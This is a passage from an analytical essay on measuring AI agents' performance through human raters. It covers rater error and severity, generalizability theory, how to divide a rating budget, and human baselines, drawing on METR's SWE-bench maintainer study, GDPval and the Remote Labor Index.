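A more serious problem for agent evaluations is that *f* depends on how hard the work is to judge. *From Alarms to Probabilities* applies the correction to people who reviewed possible faults in industrial machinery. It assumed that reviewers wrongly confirmed 5–10% of clear-cut cases, but in a blind test on hard cases they wrongly confirmed 58%. For a pool that mixed hard and easier cases, it used 15–30%. An evaluator who measures *f* on obviously bad deliverables and applies it to near misses will correct far too little.

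### From agreement to error rates

Most evaluations publish how often raters agree, and few publish how often they are wrong. With some strong assumptions, the first figure gives the second. Suppose every rater errs with probability *e*, on good and bad work alike and independently of the other raters. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*)

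GDPval's 70.8% agreement implies that *e* is 17.8%. (The equation's other solution is 82.2%, since raters with that error rate would agree equally often.) Since *s* is now 1 − *e* and *f* is *e*, the factor *s* − *f* is 1 − 2*e*, or 0.645. A true 10-point gap between two models would appear as about 6.5 points, and a model that should win 10% of comparisons would win about 24%.

A majority vote of three such raters would be wrong only 8.3% of the time by the usual formula. The same model would then score about 17%, and the 10-point gap would appear as 8.3 points. But GDPval pools individual verdicts, so the single-rater figures apply.

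GDPval's results show that this error model is too simple. If experts erred 17.8% of the time on every AI model's work, no AI model could score below 17.8%, because even one that deserved to lose every comparison would win that often by mistake. GPT-4o won 12.5%, so the 17.8% can only be an average. Experts probably make fewer errors about weak models, which would fit Patwardhan and colleagues' finding that experts agree most about those models.

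The calculation also assumes that one deliverable really is better, and it ignores ties. Some of what it treats as error will be differences in taste.

The most doubtful assumption is that raters make errors independently, since a deliverable that confuses one expert is likely to confuse another. The table shows three invented error patterns that each produce 70.8% agreement. The last two columns are for single raters and assume that errors are equally common on good and bad work.

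| How raters err | Error, one rater | Error, majority of three | A true 10-point gap shows as | A true 10% shows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate on every task | 17.8% | 8.3% | 6.5 points | 24% |
| Never on 41.6% of tasks; by coin toss on the rest | 29.2% | 29.2% | 4.2 points | 33% |
| All make the same mistake on 10% of tasks; independently on the rest | 28.3% | 19.7% | 4.3 points | 33% |

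Voting does not help in the coin-toss case, because the majority of three coin tosses is as random as a single toss. In the last row, voting removes some of the errors that raters make individually but none of the errors they share.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove a limit on rater accuracy that doesn't require raters' errors to be independent. If one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right, the average rater's accuracy is at most about the square root of the raters' agreement rate. At 70.8% agreement, the limit is 84.1%. With only two possible verdicts and equally accurate raters, it is slightly lower, at 82.2%. So the 17.8% error rate is a minimum unless raters tend to make mistakes on different deliverables. Agreement doesn't give a useful maximum, because raters can make the same mistakes.

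Having several raters judge the same work reduces the need for assumptions but doesn't remove it. Two raters' verdicts fill a two-by-two table, which gives three independent numbers. There are five unknowns, the true pass rate and each rater's *s* and *f*, plus two more if the raters' errors may be correlated, one for good work and one for bad. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* counts all seven, so an analyst has to supply four from outside knowledge. It also warns that ignoring the correlation can make tests look either better or worse than they are. Three raters give seven numbers, enough for the seven unknowns that remain if their errors are independent. An analyst could therefore estimate error rates from the Remote Labor Index's three votes if the same three people judged every project, but would have no data left to check that their errors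 are independent.

### What a score near zero shows

If raters accept good work at least as often as bad, a very low pass rate means that false acceptance is also low, and no calculation from agreement is needed to show it. The observed pass rate is a weighted average of *s*, the rate at which raters accept good work, and *f*, the rate at which they accept bad work. Since *f* is no larger than *s*, it can't be higher than the observed rate.

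In Mazeika and colleagues' 2025 results on the Remote Labor Index, Manus had the top score of 2.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.8%, so the grading process accepted at most 2.5% of Manus's bad deliverables and 0.8% of Gemini's. These limits apply to the whole process, including the majority vote and the researchers' own check of the acceptances. Individual raters may have wrongly accepted a larger share. Manus had 6 acceptances out of 240, so the 95% interval for its acceptance rate on similar projects extends to about 5.4%.

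A low score is much weaker evidence about false rejection. When nearly all the work is bad, a sample of rejections contains too little good work to show how raters treat it. The team rechecked 50 rejections, but up to 5.8% of all rejections could still have been wrong. If 5.8% were wrong, Manus's true pass rate would be 2.5% + 0.975 × 5.8%, or 8.2%, and raters would have accepted only about 31% of its good work.

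The upper limit on *f* becomes less useful as scores rise. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% shows only that *f* is at most 41.3%, and evaluators can't reuse the 2.5% limit from 2025 because it came from plainly faulty work. Suppose raters accept 2% of plainly faulty work, 40% of near misses and 95% of good work. An agent that truly passes 25% of tasks would score 25.3% if all its failures were plainly faulty, but 39.5% if half of them were near misses.

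When no validation data exist, Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible error rates. The table does this for a score of 41.3%.

| Good work accepted (*s*) | Bad work accepted (*f*) | True pass rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5% | 41.9% |
| 95% | 10% | 36.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 30.4% |
| 90% | 30% | 18.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 44.7% |

These figures show how much the meaning of a score in this range depends on how raters judge bad work that looks nearly good enough. They are not estimates of Fable 5.2's ability.

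### Tasks, raters and runs

The Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts for raters' average error, but a score also depends on which raters, tasks and agent runs were used. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 and Robert Brennan developed further, measures how much each of these contributes to variation in the score. The evaluator decides which other raters and tasks would have been equally acceptable, then estimates how much the score would have varied among them, without needing to know the true verdicts.

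The variation in acceptance judgments on one agent's work has five parts:

- *T*, from tasks, because some are harder for the agent than others
- *R*, from rater severity, because some raters accept less than others across the board
- *I*, from the interaction of tasks and raters, as when one rater is strict only about video
- *U*, from runs, because the agent does the same task better on some attempts than on others
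- *E*, from everything else, including slips of attention

If *n*ᵣ raters judge every deliverable from *n*ᵤ runs of each of *n*ₜ tasks, the standard error of the pass rate is the square root of

*T*/*n*ₜ + *R*/*n*ᵣ + *I*/(*n*ₜ*n*ᵣ) + *U*/(*n*ₜ*n*ᵤ) + *E*/(*n*ₜ*n*ᵣ*n*ᵤ)

The severity term doesn't contain *n*ₜ, so adding tasks can't reduce it. Suppose four raters do the grading, and severity in the wider pool of raters has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Severity then contributes a standard error of 10/√4, or 5 points. At a pass rate near 50%, 300 tasks contribute about 2.9 points, and the combined standard error is 5.8 points because their squares add. Increasing the number of tasks to 3,000 lowers the total only to 5.1 points, while keeping 300 tasks and using eight raters lowers it to 4.6.

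A standard deviation of 10 points in severity is a modest assumption. At a 50% pass rate, a single verdict has a variance of 0.25, and differences in severity would account for 0.01 of that, or 4%. In Lawrence's model of the 2014 conference scores, they accounted for 9% of the variance. The share was 27–33% in *L2-Bench* (2026), where people rated the tasks and grading criteria of a benchmark for language teaching. If these shares carried over to acceptance judgments, the standard deviations would be about 15 points and at least 26 points. The L2-Bench figure is probably high for this purpose, because its raters gave most tasks high marks, and severity makes up more of the variance when items differ little.

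In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) estimated the severity of 15 trained raters who had scored news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. Most of the raters were close to average, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Adjusting for severity changed the ranking of the sources. However, a model with no severity term also changed the ranking, and the researchers had to fit each source separately because they could not estimate a joint model. Both problems weaken the evidence that rater severity affected the original ranking.

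Their method, the many-facet Rasch model, treats severity as a shift in log-odds. For a single accept-or-reject question it comes down to

log-odds of acceptance = quality of the work − severity of the rater

On this model, a rater's severity changes a pass rate most when the rate is near 50%. A rater one unit harsher than average accepts 27% of the work that an average rater accepts half the time, a drop of 23 points. For work that an average rater accepts 2.5% of the time, the harsher rater accepts 0.9%, a drop of less than two points. Raters could therefore have differed widely in severity in 2025 without visibly affecting Remote Labor Index scores, but the same differences would have a much larger effect on the score of an agent near 40%.

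### What more tasks can't fix

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied generalizability theory to 22 agent benchmarks, with 30,859 attempts at tasks. They studied scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. The mathematics is the same for raters. With raters in place of scaffolds, their measure of how reliably an evaluation ranks models is

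reliability = *M* / (*M* + *MT*/*n*ₜ + *MR*/*n*ᵣ + *E*/(*n*ₜ*n*ᵣ))

*M* is the variance from lasting differences between models. *MT* is the variance that arises because some models do better on particular tasks, and *MR* is the variance that arises because some do better with particular raters. *MT* and *MR* are each a single quantity, not a product. As the number of tasks grows, the contributions of *MT* and *E* shrink toward zero but that of *MR* does not, so reliability levels off below 1.

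In Hardy and colleagues' data, the reliability of model rankings levelled off early as tasks were added. Infinitely many tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks they analysed individually. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold on the same benchmarks were very reliable, at 0.935 or above, because the scaffold's effect counts as part of the result when pairs are ranked. A panel's ranking of agents could likewise be very stable for that panel but an unreliable guide to what other raters would prefer.

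The formula omits rater severity because a harsh rater who judges every model lowers all the models' scores together. It has to include severity when different raters judge different models, or when people read the score as an absolute level. Hardy and colleagues found absolute scores substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

Such analyses need more raters than most evaluations have. Hardy and colleagues had two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and their estimate of how well two scaffolds agree on Online-Mind2Web was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models with four scaffolds and four benchmarks, and its interval for reliability ran from 0 to 0.88. Four raters would give equally imprecise results. If their severities had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the standard deviation in the whole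 pool would run from about 6 to 37 points, assuming a normal distribution.

Repeating only the part of an evaluation that is easiest to repeat can also mislead. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), if a language model rates work consistently across runs with the same prompt, this shows only that the ratings are stable for that model and prompt. Similarly, asking one person to grade everything twice measures how consistently they grade, but not how severely they grade.

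### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, every rater judges every task, while in a nested design, each rater or group of raters judges separate tasks. If one rater accepts 20% of one batch and another accepts 40% of a different batch, the evaluator can't tell whether the first rater is harsher or had the harder batch. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend several ratings for each output, with enough overlap to link all the raters. Partial overlap is enough, and many of the summaries in their own data had only one rater.

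When comparing two agents, it is best to have the same raters judge both, because each rater's severity then affects both scores and largely cancels out in the difference. A rater's preference for one agent's style does not cancel out. For the same reasons, it is best to use the same raters for the agent and the human baseline when dividing the agent's pass rate by the baseline's.

Full crossing limits a study to the few raters who have time to judge everything, which is a drawback when estimating a pass rate on its own. The Remote Labor Index needs 720 verdicts per agent, three for each of 240 projects. If six raters gave 120 verdicts each, a severity spread of 10 points would add a standard error of 4.1 points. If 60 raters gave 12 each, it would add only 1.3 points, but training them would cost more and each would get less practice. GDPval similarly spreads the work by dividing it by occupation,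 so an expert with one occupation can affect at most five of the 220 tasks.

Evaluators also need to record who gave each verdict. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens if they don't, using 350 chatbot conversations, all labelled for safety by the same 123 people. It simulated a comparison between a model that matched the raters and one with 30% of its responses scrambled. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis assumed that each conversation had different raters, and 0.045 when it accounted for the same people rating many conversations. In another dataset, where all 20 comments in a batch had the same raters, accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed to detect the difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

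In the earlier example with four raters and 300 tasks, an evaluator who ignored severity would report a margin of about ±6 points, when the correct margin is about ±11.

### Dividing a budget between tasks and raters

Suppose an evaluator can pay for 600 verdicts, the agent's true average acceptance rate is 50%, and raters have a kappa of 0.4. A single verdict then has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.10 comes from differences between tasks and 0.15 from disagreement about the same task. With *k* verdicts per task, the variance of the average is (0.10*k* + 0.15)/600. The table leaves out rater severity, which adds the same amount to each row if the number of raters and their shares of the work stay the same.

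| Verdicts per task | Tasks | Standard error (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 200 | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 60 | 4.4 points |

Using each verdict to rate a new task is the most precise choice, and some experiments support it. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading a fixed budget across more items did better in all 15 simulated budget conditions, and significantly better in 14.

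But tasks cost money too, as does running the agent on them. Allowing for this, the best number of verdicts per task is

*k* = √[(cost per task / cost per verdict) × (variance within tasks / variance between tasks)]

At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, an 11.4-minute verdict on the Remote Labor Index costs $5.70. The agents' usual budget in July 2026 was $50 a project, which would pay for about 8.8 verdicts. With the variances above, *k* is √(8.8 × 1.5), or 3.6, so three raters per project is sensible even if the projects themselves are free.

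Collecting several verdicts per task can also reduce bias in the pass rate. If raters err independently 17.8% of the time and an agent's true pass rate is 10%, single verdicts on 600 tasks will give a pass rate of about 24%, while majority votes on 200 tasks, with three verdicts each, will give about 17%. The majority votes have a wider interval but come closer to the true rate. Alternatively, an evaluator can collect single verdicts on most tasks and have experts examine a random subset slowly enough to establish which deliverables are good. The evaluator can then estimate *s* and *f* from the subset and correct the whole score.

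*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual three to five raters per example are too few to capture the full range of opinion and that at least ten are necessary, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. It also found that about 1,000 ratings could be enough if the evaluator divided them well between examples and raters. Scores based on a majority vote needed more examples and fewer raters than scores that capture the range of views.

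That rule has exceptions. When the 2026 simulations by Pandita and colleagues measured accuracy against the most common label, the smallest budget that could detect a difference in accuracy worked best with one rating per item for the toxicity comments, but with 40 ratings per item for the safety conversations. Evaluators could estimate the variances for their own tasks before committing the full budget by running a pilot in which several raters judge the same few dozen deliverables.

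The number of agent runs is part of the same decision. If extra runs had cost nothing, nine runs with one expert each would have given GDPval a more precise average than three runs with three experts each, because more runs average out more of the variation between runs. But each deliverable would then have had only one verdict, so the team could not have measured how often its experts agreed.

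## Why human work must be judged by the same raters

Readers can't tell from an agent's acceptance rate alone how the agent compares with a competent professional. Suppose raters accept 34% of the agent's work. The agent succeeds about a third as often as the professional if the same raters would accept everything the professional delivered, but half as often if they would accept only 68% of it.

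An agent's pass rate needs to be compared with a human baseline, which is the pass rate of professionals' work when the same raters judge it under the same conditions. This baseline may be below 100% even if a client paid for the work or a project adopted it, because other raters may disagree with that decision. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, each rejected about half of those the other accepted.

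### Code that maintainers had already merged

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI agents can do, published a study in March 2026 that measured such a baseline. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and its code change passes if it satisfies hidden tests. METR wanted to know whether the projects' maintainers would merge the changes that pass.

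METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes, mixed in with the others, which were a random half of those the projects had merged to fix the same problems. The maintainers knew that humans had written some of the changes, but METR didn't tell them which. They accepted each change or requested revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the change was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

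The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human changes (68%). On average, the human changes were about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and around 85% of them were at least 80% of the way there. METR infers that the maintainers' subjective preferences play some part in the final decision.

METR then divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After scaling, maintainer acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without scaling, the gap was 34.9 points. The averages in the table are calculated from these two gaps.

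| | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, unscaled | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| Agents, divided by the human baseline | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |
| Merged human changes | 100% | 68% | 32 points |

Without the 47 human changes, METR would have attributed the entire 34.9-point gap to the agents. Accounting for how the maintainers judged human code removes nearly a third of it.

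METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' test-passing changes even after the adjustment, though the averages above put the share at about 42%. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, which would be faults under almost any standard. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of faults differed between models. Claude 4 Opus's acceptance rate was only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures concerned only code quality.

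### How firm the gap is

A baseline from 47 changes is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so an agent with 34% acceptance could have a scaled score anywhere from 42% to 62%, even if the 34% were exact. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty.

Averaging over five models doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the baseline, because METR divides all their scores by the same 68%. By a rough calculation, the baseline adds a standard error of 3.3 points to the average gap, more than the 2.7 that METR reports. Combining the two gives an interval of about 16 to 33 points. The gap would disappear only if the true baseline were about 39%, so the data strongly support a gap but leave its size uncertain.

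The gap also depends on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing changes for 27 problems, and they found a valid change for only one problem (3.7%). The 95% upper limit on that rate is 19%, and the changes came from a pilot and a later check, not from a random sample.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a reason to suspect the true share is higher. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one problem from the pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so an agent that fixes the problem but gives its function another name will fail. The scaled gap falls from 24.2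 points to about 22 if maintainers would accept 3.7% of all test-failing changes, and to about 12 if they would accept 19%.

These flaws also affect the 100% that human changes score on the tests. Each set of tests accompanies one developer's fix, so that fix passes. Another competent developer who hadn't seen the fix could fail the pylint tests for the same reason as an agent. The 100% therefore applies only to the original fixes, and developers in general would probably score lower.

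An agent whose model memorized the original fix during training may submit something very close to it, which would raise its score with both the tests and the maintainers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. None of these is among METR's five models, but the developers of those five had access to the same public code.

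### The slower trend and the shorter time horizon

METR also reports that maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is weak, because its standard error of 5.5 makes it significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. When METR dropped GPT-5, the only model in the sample that was not state of the art at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the estimate reversed, with maintainer acceptance rising faster than test scores.

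Maintainers' unscaled acceptance rate would rise more slowly than the test pass rate even if maintainers and tests agreed about which work was good. If maintainers accept only 68% of good changes, each extra percentage point of good work raises their acceptance rate by 0.68 points. This makes the unscaled difference, 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6, look stronger. Comparing rates of progress, as well as levels, therefore requires a human baseline.

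Entropic Thoughts' *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that LLMs' ability to write mergeable code apparently showed no trend in 2025, though its author admits to calling slight positive trends "no trend". METR's data cover too few models to settle the question.

METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on maintainers' judgments. METR considers the gap between the two horizons robust but draws no conclusion about whether they grow at different rates, because the interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months. The benchmark gives task lengths only as ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and covers too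 narrow a span of lengths for precise estimates.

The maintainers' 8-minute horizon may also be too short because METR may not have scaled pass rates to the human baseline before fitting its curves. Its description of the fitting doesn't mention scaling. If it used unscaled verdicts, the maintainers' horizon is the task length at which agents reach 50% acceptance, which is 74% of the human baseline. The tests' horizon requires only 50% of the human baseline, because that baseline is 100%.

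### How the review differed from ordinary work

The agents had one attempt at each problem, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a reviewer comments, and the merged changes are the final versions. Maintainers might accept fewer than 68% of developers' first drafts, so the baseline mainly shows how often maintainers repeat a decision to merge, rather than how agents compare with humans who get one attempt. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting and feedback could fix many of the faults.

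The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automated checks that normally run on every proposed change. Instead, METR told them that the changes had passed a test-based grader. It asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents, and it removed debugging files agents had left behind.

Some of these conditions could have shifted the baseline. Maintainers may have recognised changes already in their own project and accepted them more readily. Standards may also have risen since the original merge, which would lower acceptance of the human code. The human changes averaged only about 17 lines, and longer changes give a reviewer more to object to. METR found no evidence that maintainers became harsher or more lenient when they saw the same problem again.

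A human baseline applies only to the question that raters answered. When METR counted a change as a pass if it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unscaled gap between tests and maintainers fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. About 85% of human changes meet roughly this lower standard, and dividing the maintainers' pass rate for agent changes by 85% reduces the gap to about 18 points. An evaluator therefore can't use the 68% baseline in a study with a different pass mark.

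### What dividing by the baseline assumes

A scaled score of 50% suggests that half of the agent's work is good. That is exactly true only under three conditions:

1. All the human work in the baseline is good.
2. Raters never accept bad work.
3. Raters accept good work from the agent as often as good work from humans.

The table shows what an agent's 34% would mean if only one condition failed at a time and the human baseline were still 68%. The calculations use invented error rates.

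| Situation | Share of the agent's work that is good |
|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 50% |
| Raters accept 5% of bad work | 46% |
| Raters accept 10% of bad work | 41% |
| Raters accept only 60% of the agent's good work | 57% |
| Only 80% of the human work is good | 40% |

The rows for bad work use the Rogan–Gladen correction, taking the human baseline as the rate at which raters accept good work. If raters accept 5% of bad work, the corrected score is (34 − 5)/(68 − 5), or 46%. Simple division gives too high a score because an agent that did everything badly would still have 5% of its work accepted, for a scaled score of 5/68, or 7%.

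A human baseline can show that raters are too harsh, but not that they are too lenient. Raters who accept everything will give both the professionals and the agent 100%, and dividing the agent's rate by the professionals' rate still gives 100%. An evaluator can detect leniency only by including some work that is known to be bad.

Whether raters treat agents and humans alike depends largely on blinding. METR withheld the source of each change but acknowledges that AI-written code often has recognisable patterns. A maintainer who distrusts such code might reject good changes, which would make the scaled score too low.

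The 68% in the last row could have different explanations. All 47 human changes may have been good, with the maintainers wrongly rejecting about a third of them. Or 80% may have been good by current standards, with the maintainers accepting 85% of those, which also gives 68%. In the second case, only 40% of the agent's work is good, but that is still half the human rate. It is therefore safer to read a scaled score of 50% as "half as often as merged human code" than as "half of all tasks done well".

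### Severe maintainer or difficult project?

The scaled gap between tests and maintainers was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Agents may write especially poor code for pytest, or the pytest maintainer may be especially strict. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the data can't separate these explanations. Scikit-learn had two, but METR randomly assigned each change to one of them, so their verdicts don't show how often they would agree about the same change.

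A separate baseline for each maintainer would help. Suppose an agent does half its tasks well in each of two projects. One maintainer accepts 80% of good work and the other 50%, and neither accepts bad work. The agent's pass rates are 40% and 25%. Dividing each rate by that maintainer's baseline gives 50% in both projects, which is correct. Dividing both by the average baseline of 65% gives 62% and 38%, so the agent appears much better at one project than the other.

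Splitting 47 human changes evenly over three projects would leave only about 16 for each. At a true baseline of 68%, the 95% margin of error for one project would be about ±23 points. METR could narrow this by having the maintainers review all 95 human changes, but adding a second maintainer for Sphinx and pytest would better show how much acceptance depends on the individual maintainer.

### Human work as the yardstick

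In the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, raters use the professional's deliverable as the standard for judging the agent's. They don't decide whether to accept the professional's deliverable itself.

Nobody has measured how often a professional would pass the Remote Labor Index's evaluation. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the human Elo score at 1,000, but that only sets the scale. Their evaluation doesn't have a second freelancer complete the same project and raters judge that work without knowing its source.

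A second freelancer of equal skill would probably score below 100% if judged as the agent is. To pass, work has to satisfy the brief as well as the reference does, and the second freelancer would sometimes do worse than the first. If raters considered the two deliverables equal on 60% of projects and each freelancer did better on half of the rest, the second would pass 80%. The second freelancer might also know less about the job, because the first had worked for the original client and supplied the brief and input files afterwards. For fewer than 20 projects, the team added notes for raters, in some cases because the reference contained features that the brief no longer requested.

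The freelancers also chose which past work to offer, and they had good reason to pick work they were proud of. They were experienced, averaging 89 earlier jobs on Upwork. The reference may therefore be better than what a client would typically receive.

The table shows how the highest scores from July and November 2026 would change under several assumed baselines. It uses simple division, so it also assumes that raters accept no bad work.

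| Assumed pass rate of a second professional | Claude Fable 5 (15.8%) | Claude Fable 5.2 (41.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.8% | 41.3% |
| 80% | 19.8% | 51.6% |
| 68% | 23.2% | 60.7% |
| 50% | 31.6% | 82.6% |

The human baseline matters little when an agent's score is low. If professionals passed only half the time, Manus's 2.5% in 2025 would be 5% of their pass rate, and we would still conclude that agents failed nearly everything. A score of 41.3% could put an agent well short of a typical professional or fairly close to one, depending on the baseline.

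A blind test of the Remote Labor Index would require changing its procedure. Raters currently know that the "alternative" is the AI's work, and their training covers common AI faults, such as nonsensical text in images and objects that change shape between files. They would have to judge a second professional's work as an "alternative" without knowing that some alternatives came from people.

GDPval comes closer to having a baseline, because the same expert judges both deliverables without labels and any harshness applies to both. For a model equal to the human expert, wins and ties together come to (1 + *t*)/2, where *t* is the share of ties. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, list two scores that show why this matters:

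| Model | Wins | Ties | Wins plus ties | Score at equality (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 74% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 50% | 21% | 71% | 60.5% |

The two models' headline scores differ by three points, but in this comparison GPT-5.2 Pro is 17 points above equality with the human deliverables and GPT-5.2 (xhigh) is only 10.5 points above. The models tested in the original GDPval paper were all still behind the human deliverables, and a later version of that paper by Patwardhan and colleagues corrects "just over half the tasks" to "just under half".

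An AI agent that matches one expert's deliverable may not match experts in general. The expert who wrote each task also produced the human deliverable, and might know things about the job that the request leaves out. Patwardhan and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another member of the occupation confirm that the task was possible with the context provided. Graders rated 89% of the prompts well specified and about 8% underspecified. GPT-5 did worse when the team shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, so missing context can affect the result.

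Patwardhan and colleagues don't report any comparison between two human deliverables for the same task. If a second expert won or tied against the task's author less often than (1 + *t*)/2, the models' scores would understate how they compare with ordinary experts, and if more often, the scores would overstate it. Their estimates of cost savings also leave out the time needed to review a professional's work and the possibility that this work is itself undesirable, and METR's 68% suggests that neither omission is trivial.

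### How well other studies measure humans

Problems with human baselines are common across AI research. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines used in evaluations of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current AI products. They drew on measurement theory and earlier AI evaluations to recommend how to design, carry out and report baselines, then turned the recommendations into a checklist and applied it to the 115 studies. Most of these baselines measure how well people do on a test, but the same problems arise when raters judge people's work.

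*Position* concludes that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between humans and AI reliably. According to its plain-language summary, for example, many studies test too few people, and some give the people and the AI systems tasks that are not really the same.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index generally have only one professional's deliverable per task, so they can't be used to measure how much professionals differ. METR's human developers and agents worked on the same problems, but only the developers could revise their code after review, so the two groups were not really doing the same task.

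Many evaluations have no human baseline, or describe it too briefly for readers to judge it. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports of 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a numerical score. One report stated a time limit for the people tested, and one gave the screen resolution. A low human score on an image test could mean that the questions were hard, that people were rushed or that they couldn't see the details.

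Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and provide another point of reference. For acceptance judgments, they would also need to state who judged the human work and whether those raters knew its source.

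### Is a baseline worth the cost?

Adding a human baseline to GDPval would cost about as much as adding one more model, which weakens the main objection to human baselines, that professionals are expensive. On GDPval's 220 graded tasks, an expert's work costs $361 on average and a grader's first review costs $86, both at median wages. A second human deliverable for every task would cost about $79,000, and three reviews of each would bring the total to about $136,000. At the same rates, the nine comparisons per task that GDPval uses for each model cost about $170,000. Later reviews of a familiar task probably take less time, and experienced experts cost more than the median wage, but the two totals would clearly still be similar.

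For the Remote Labor Index, hiring new freelancers for 60 randomly chosen projects would cost about $38,000 at the average price. If 68% of their deliverables passed, the 95% margin of error would be about ±12 points. It would be cheaper to have raters judge the existing professional deliverables against the brief alone, mixed with agents' work and unlabeled. This would measure something slightly different, because raters would no longer have a reference.

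The evaluator can also reuse the human work for later agents. New raters have to judge it again, because the baseline depends on their standards, but the expensive part, producing the work, is already done. METR avoided that expense by using existing code.

When dividing a fixed rating budget, an evaluator should consider the precision of both rates. If *A* is the agent's pass rate on *n* deliverables and *H* is the human baseline from *m* deliverables, the relative standard error of the scaled score is approximately the square root of

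(1 − *A*)/(*An*) + (1 − *H*)/(*Hm*)

This treats the two sets of verdicts as independent. For rates of 34% and 68%, the estimate is most precise when raters judge about one human deliverable for every two from the agent. An evaluator who tests several agents can compare them all with the same human deliverables, so the baseline uses a smaller share of the budget.

A second objection, that ranking agents doesn't require a baseline, is correct when the same raters judge every agent on the same tasks, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. Rankings can also stay nearly the same when the scores contain large errors. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge greatly overstated the newest models' pass rates, but its ranking of models still had a rank correlation of 0.90 with that of human raters.

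Someone choosing between two agents may need only a ranking, which GDPval-AA is designed to provide. As Brand and Burnham explain, it uses a language model to compare AI outputs with each other and includes no human work, so it can't show how often a model matches a professional. A company needs that information to decide whether to give an agent work that it now gives to freelancers.

Rankings also become unreliable when different raters judge different agents. Having every panel judge the same human deliverables can reveal a change in standards. Suppose one panel accepts 70% of the human deliverables and 28% of an older agent's, while a later panel accepts 84% of the human deliverables and 33.6% of a newer agent's. Each agent's acceptance rate is 40% of the human rate, so the newer agent's 5.6-point lead could come entirely from the more lenient panel.

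## How the standard changes while people grade

A rater's standard can change from one deliverable to the next, even when the instructions stay the same. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) used the term "criteria drift" for one form of this, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but revise those criteria as they grade. If the standard changes between two evaluations, the pass rate changes too, and readers may mistake the change for progress or miss real progress.

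### The study that named criteria drift

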